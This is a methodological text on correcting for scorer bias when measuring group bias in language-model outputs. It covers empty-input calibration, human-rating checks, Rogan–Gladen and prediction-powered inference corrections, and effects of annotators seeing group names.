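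### Correcting with an empty text

A language model used as a scorer may favour one label even when there is no text to score. *Towards Informative Few-Shot Prompt with Maximum Information Gain for In-Context Learning* (Liu and Wang, 2023) reports that a model given a sentiment prompt with empty inputs such as "N/A" still gave "positive" a probability of over 90%. Liu and Wang corrected for this by dividing each label's probability by its probability for the empty inputs, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Using the correction when choosing worked examples raised the average accuracy of an older model, GPT-J, from 47.8% to 55.9% on six classification tasks. They did not test the correction on identity terms.

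The usual form of the correction uses the same empty input for every text, so it can't remove a bias between groups. A researcher could adapt it by adding the identity term to the empty input and measuring a separate baseline for each group. This resembles subtracting the score of a bare sentence, but it adjusts the odds (the probability of a label divided by the probability of the alternative), which causes less distortion when probabilities are near 0 or 1.

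The offensiveness scores from HolisticBias show the difference. Suppose a bare sentence scores 25% with "gay" in it and 2.5% without. Subtracting the 22.5-point gap would lower a hateful sentence's score from 99.5% to 77%. The identity term multiplies the bare sentence's odds by 13, and dividing the hateful sentence's odds by 13 lowers its score only to 94%. The adapted correction still assumes that the term multiplies the odds by the same factor in every sentence.

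## Human ratings and statistical correction

The controls described so far compare a scorer with itself or with other scorers. To measure how far its scores are from the correct ones, a researcher needs people to rate some of the same texts. Studies that do this usually report one figure for overall agreement with the ratings, but a scorer can match the ratings very well overall and still be biased between groups.

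Suppose a scorer matches human scores exactly, except that it rates every text about group A 0.05 lower. If half the texts are about A and the human scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation between the two sets of scores is still 0.997. Yet the scorer would show a gap of 0.05 for a language model that treats the groups alike. High accuracy can hide an even larger gap. A scorer that labels 92% of 2,000 texts correctly makes 160 errors. If half the texts are about A, and all the errors are harmless texts about A labelled negative, they create a gap of 16 percentage points.

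TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, found a milder case of this in the toxicity classifier Perspective. They compared its labels with human labels for 448,000 comments on news sites. Its accuracy was 92%, but it wrongly labeled comments toxic more often when they disclosed someone's race or ethnicity. The correlation between such disclosure and the errors was only 0.12, but that was enough to make comments with more likes falsely appear slightly less toxic, a relationship absent from the human labels. Of 48 earlier studies that used trained text classifiers, 85% reported figures such as precision or recall, and one corrected its results for the classifier's errors.

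A more useful check counts the errors in each direction. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), a person and the language model Opus 4.8 each classified 720 cases as treating two groups equally, favouring the privileged group or favouring the marginalised group. They agreed on 98.8% of cases. Both classified 232 cases as favouring the privileged group, while the model classified 78 as favouring the marginalised group and the person classified 73. The errors therefore shifted the balance by only five cases, or 0.7 percentage points. However, the only human annotator was an author who knew the study's hypotheses, so independent raters need to repeat the check.

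### What 50 texts per prompt can show

Huang and colleagues had 19 people rate 600 texts, with two people rating each. They compared their scorers with the human ratings on 100 random texts, counting a negative rating as 0, a neutral one as 0.5 and a positive one as 1. The rank correlations were 0.75 for Google's service, 0.79 for the BERT classifier and 0.67 for the word count. Some of the mismatch comes from disagreement among the raters, whose average kappa was a moderate 0.47 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

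These correlations cover all the texts together, so they can't show whether a scorer rates texts about bakers too high. A breakdown by group would have needed many more ratings, because 100 texts spread over 29 occupations would be three or four for each.

The human-rated gaps mentioned earlier, each between 50 texts from one prompt and 50 from another, come from before the training meant to reduce bias. People also rated texts written after it, and the Wasserstein-1 distances shrank:

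| Prompts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a designer, and you" / "You are an accountant, and you" | 0.333 | 0.056 |
| "Libya is" / "Iceland is" | 0.291 | 0.155 |

If a third of the texts from every prompt were negative, a third neutral and a third positive, two batches of 50 would be about 0.075 apart on average by chance, and more than 0.155 apart about 6% of the time. Both distances before training are well above 0.155. After training, the distance between designers and accountants is 0.056, which is no larger than chance would produce, so the ratings support a real reduction for that pair. The evidence for Libya and Iceland is weaker because each distance has a standard error of roughly 0.08, so the fall from 0.291 to 0.155 could be noise.

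Fifty texts per prompt can therefore reveal a very large gap for those prompts, but they are too few to establish a small one. Under the same assumptions, a researcher would need about 1,000 rated texts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in the means.

### Correcting for unequal error rates

If people can't rate everything, they can measure how often the scorer is wrong, and the researcher can adjust its results. Suppose the scorer labels each text either negative or not. Its sensitivity is the share of truly negative texts that it labels negative, and its false-positive rate is the share of the other texts that it wrongly labels negative, with human ratings taken as the truth. The rate of negative labels is then

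observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models used as judges. The correction works only if the scorer does better than guessing, meaning its sensitivity exceeds its false-positive rate.

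For a template test, the researcher needs separate error rates for each group. In this invented example, the scorer detects negative texts equally well for both groups but raises more false alarms about A:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed negative rate | 30% | 24% | 6 points |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 | |
| False-positive rate | 0.15 | 0.08 | |
| Corrected negative rate | 23.1% | 22.2% | 0.9 points |

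Nearly all of the gap came from the scorer. Using the average false-positive rate, 0.115, to correct both groups would give 27.0% and 18.2%. The gap would grow to 8.8 points, so this correction would be worse than none.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same mistake on real data, comparing two language models instead of two groups. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a judge's uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared pair of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval (49 to 19 points behind) that excluded zero. With separate error rates, the estimated difference was close to zero, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity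 exceeded its false-positive rate by only 0.09, and the correction divides by that difference, which magnifies every error.

### How uncertain error rates widen the interval

The error rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of human ratings. Write p for the observed rate, θ for the corrected rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate. If the scorer labels n texts, and people have rated m₁ negative texts and m₀ others to measure its errors, the variance that Lee and colleagues give is

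Var = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² · s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)².

Only the first term shrinks when the scorer labels more texts. The other two depend on the human ratings. In the example, suppose the scorer labels 1,000 texts per group, and people rate another 200 per group, 50 of them negative:

| Estimate | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 6.0 points | 2 to 10 |
| Corrected, error rates known exactly | 0.9 points | −5 to 7 |
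| Corrected, error rates from 200 ratings per group | 0.9 points | −10 to 12 |
| The same, with unlimited machine-labelled texts | 0.9 points | −9 to 11 |

The uncorrected interval is narrow but centred on the wrong number. The corrected interval is wide enough to include the original six points, so the researcher can't conclude that the language model treats the groups alike.

The correction can give impossible results when there are very few ratings. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated a judge's false-positive rate on one dataset from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

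The bootstrap described earlier, which resamples whole templates, can include this uncertainty if each repetition also draws new classifier error rates for each group and reapplies the correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a similar method. It used GPT-5.4 to classify pairs of comments by different reviewers as similar or not, and had human labels for 164 pairs. In each of 10,000 repetitions, the researchers resampled the reviewed papers, drew new values for GPT-5.4's error rates and applied the correction again.

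Using only the 200 human ratings per group would give an interval from about −7 to 9 in the example, which is narrower than the corrected interval would be even with unlimited machine labels. Lee and colleagues found the same when they tested seven language models as judges on users' choices between pairs of chatbot answers. The correction did not beat averaging the human labels for any of the seven. On another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction to do better.

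### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the human ratings only to measure the scorer's errors, although they also contain information about the gap itself. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses the ratings for both purposes. It takes the scorer's average over many texts and subtracts the scorer's average error on the few texts that people have also rated. The proof that its 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time in large samples requires no assumption about how the scorer works. In one of the paper's examples, the method needed 189 labelled images to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, compared with 449 using human labels alone.

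For a gap between two groups, let F be the scorer's mean score for the texts that nobody has rated, and E its mean error (score minus human rating) on the rated texts. The estimate is

gap = (F_A − F_B) − (E_A − E_B).

The first bracket is the raw gap and the second is the estimated scorer bias. If the raw gap is −0.10, and the scorer rates texts about A 0.06 too low and texts about B 0.01 too low, the corrected gap is −0.10 − (−0.06 + 0.01) = −0.05. For a group with N unrated and n rated texts, the variance is

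Var = (variance of the scores)/N + (variance of the errors)/n.

Adding the variances for A and B and taking the square root gives the standard error of the gap.

This correction also covers the scorer's reaction to associated words such as "mosque", which the crossed design leaves in the model part. If the human raters don't share that reaction, it goes into E without anyone having to list the words.

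A poor scorer can make the interval wider than human ratings alone would. *PPI++* (2023) therefore gives the scores a weight λ:

group mean = mean human rating + λ × (F − scorer's mean on the rated texts).

Setting the weight λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the scorer. The software chooses the weight that makes the interval narrowest. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to evaluation metrics, points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the scorer is biased.

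With the error rates from the invented example, and again 1,000 unrated and 200 rated texts per group, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | 95% interval around a gap of 0.9 points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | −10 to 12 |
| Human ratings only | −7 to 9 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | −7 to 9 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ (about one half) | −6 to 7 |

Using the best weight helps about as much as adding 110 human ratings per group, a useful but modest saving. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found the weighted method more efficient than Rogan–Gladen for yes-or-no labels.

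The method depends on a random sample. If people rate only the texts with the most extreme scores, the average error on those texts won't match the average error on the rest. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid even if the share of negative texts differs between the rated texts and the full set, as long as the scorer's error rates are the same in both. A researcher who wants to reuse ratings from an older study may therefore prefer this correction, but has to check that each group's error rates are the same in the new study.

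A random sample can also be unrepresentative by chance. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the weighted method correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at about 15 points when the true lead was 4.8, which fell outside its interval of 6 to 24. The estimate was nearly the same with a second judge, which suggests that the labelled sample happened to favour Gemma.

### When annotators see the group

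Both corrections move the scorer's results towards the human ratings. If the raters score texts about A 0.03 too low, the corrected gap will include that 0.03 error, and more ratings of the same kind will only make the researcher more confident in the wrong gap.

An experiment on political texts shows how a label can affect raters. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, gave each of ten trained coders 200 statements about immigration from election manifestos. They attached party names at random and left some statements without one. Coders were more likely to classify a statement as pro-immigration if it carried the Green party's name, while the names of the mainstream centre-left and centre-right parties had no effect. The coders seemed to rely on the party mainly when a statement was ambiguous. (Language models given the same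 task also react to the party name, as Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, found.)

A template test can use the same design. The researcher makes a neutral copy of each text, as with the "XYZ" replacement, and randomly assigns the two versions to different raters. Invented results might look like this:

| | Group visible | Group hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating, texts about A | 0.48 | 0.53 |
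| Mean rating, texts about B | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gap | −0.09 | −0.04 |

The hidden condition measures how favourable the text is apart from the group's name. The visible condition measures how people judge the full text, including the name. The remaining 0.05 is the raters' reaction to the name, which, like a scorer's reaction, may be prejudiced or justified.

The group named in a text can justify a different rating. For *Challenges in Annotating Datasets to Quantify Bias in Under-represented Society*, Yogarajan, Dobbie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-2 continue templates about Māori, Pacific and white New Zealanders, and three annotators rated 285 texts for regard. In one text, a Māori person "earned money by selling their land to the white people". All three annotators rated it negative, and the paper connects it with New Zealand's history of land loss. If the placeholder "XYZ" replaced the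 Māori person, the text could describe an ordinary property sale.

Those annotators saw the group's name, and all three agreed on only 96 texts, about a third. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, where the name was hidden, kappa for regard was 0.49 with all the answer options and 0.67 for the texts rated positive, neutral or negative. The visible names could explain the difference in agreement, but so could differences in the groups, texts and answer options, so only a randomised comparison would show whether the visible names mattered. Low agreement also affects the Rogan–Gladen correction, which counts every human mistake as a mistake by the scorer.

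Hiding information from raters can bias their ratings. Sap (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told that it was in African American English. Without that information, they apparently mistook some features of the dialect for rudeness. If a language model continues a template in dialect, a neutral copy keeps the unfamiliar wording but removes the clue that would explain it to raters.

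The scorer's output should always be hidden from the human raters. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls people towards agreeing with it. Any such pull makes the scorer's errors look rarer than they are.

Human ratings also depend on who gives them. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings by members of the group a text targets with ratings by outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than members did, and content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. A panel of outsiders only could report a toxicity gap between texts about Asian people and texts about Black people that a panel of members would not.

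In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) handle such disagreement by estimating a separate average for each group of raters. They estimated how offensive different age groups found a set of comments. When they used only ratings from GPT-5.2, prompted without examples, the confidence intervals contained the true average just 11.7% of the time. Prediction-powered inference raised this to 95%. They also collected more ratings from people whose views the model predicted badly, such as those over 50. In a template test, the same approach would give one gap based on group A's ratings of the texts and another based on group B's, each with its own interval.
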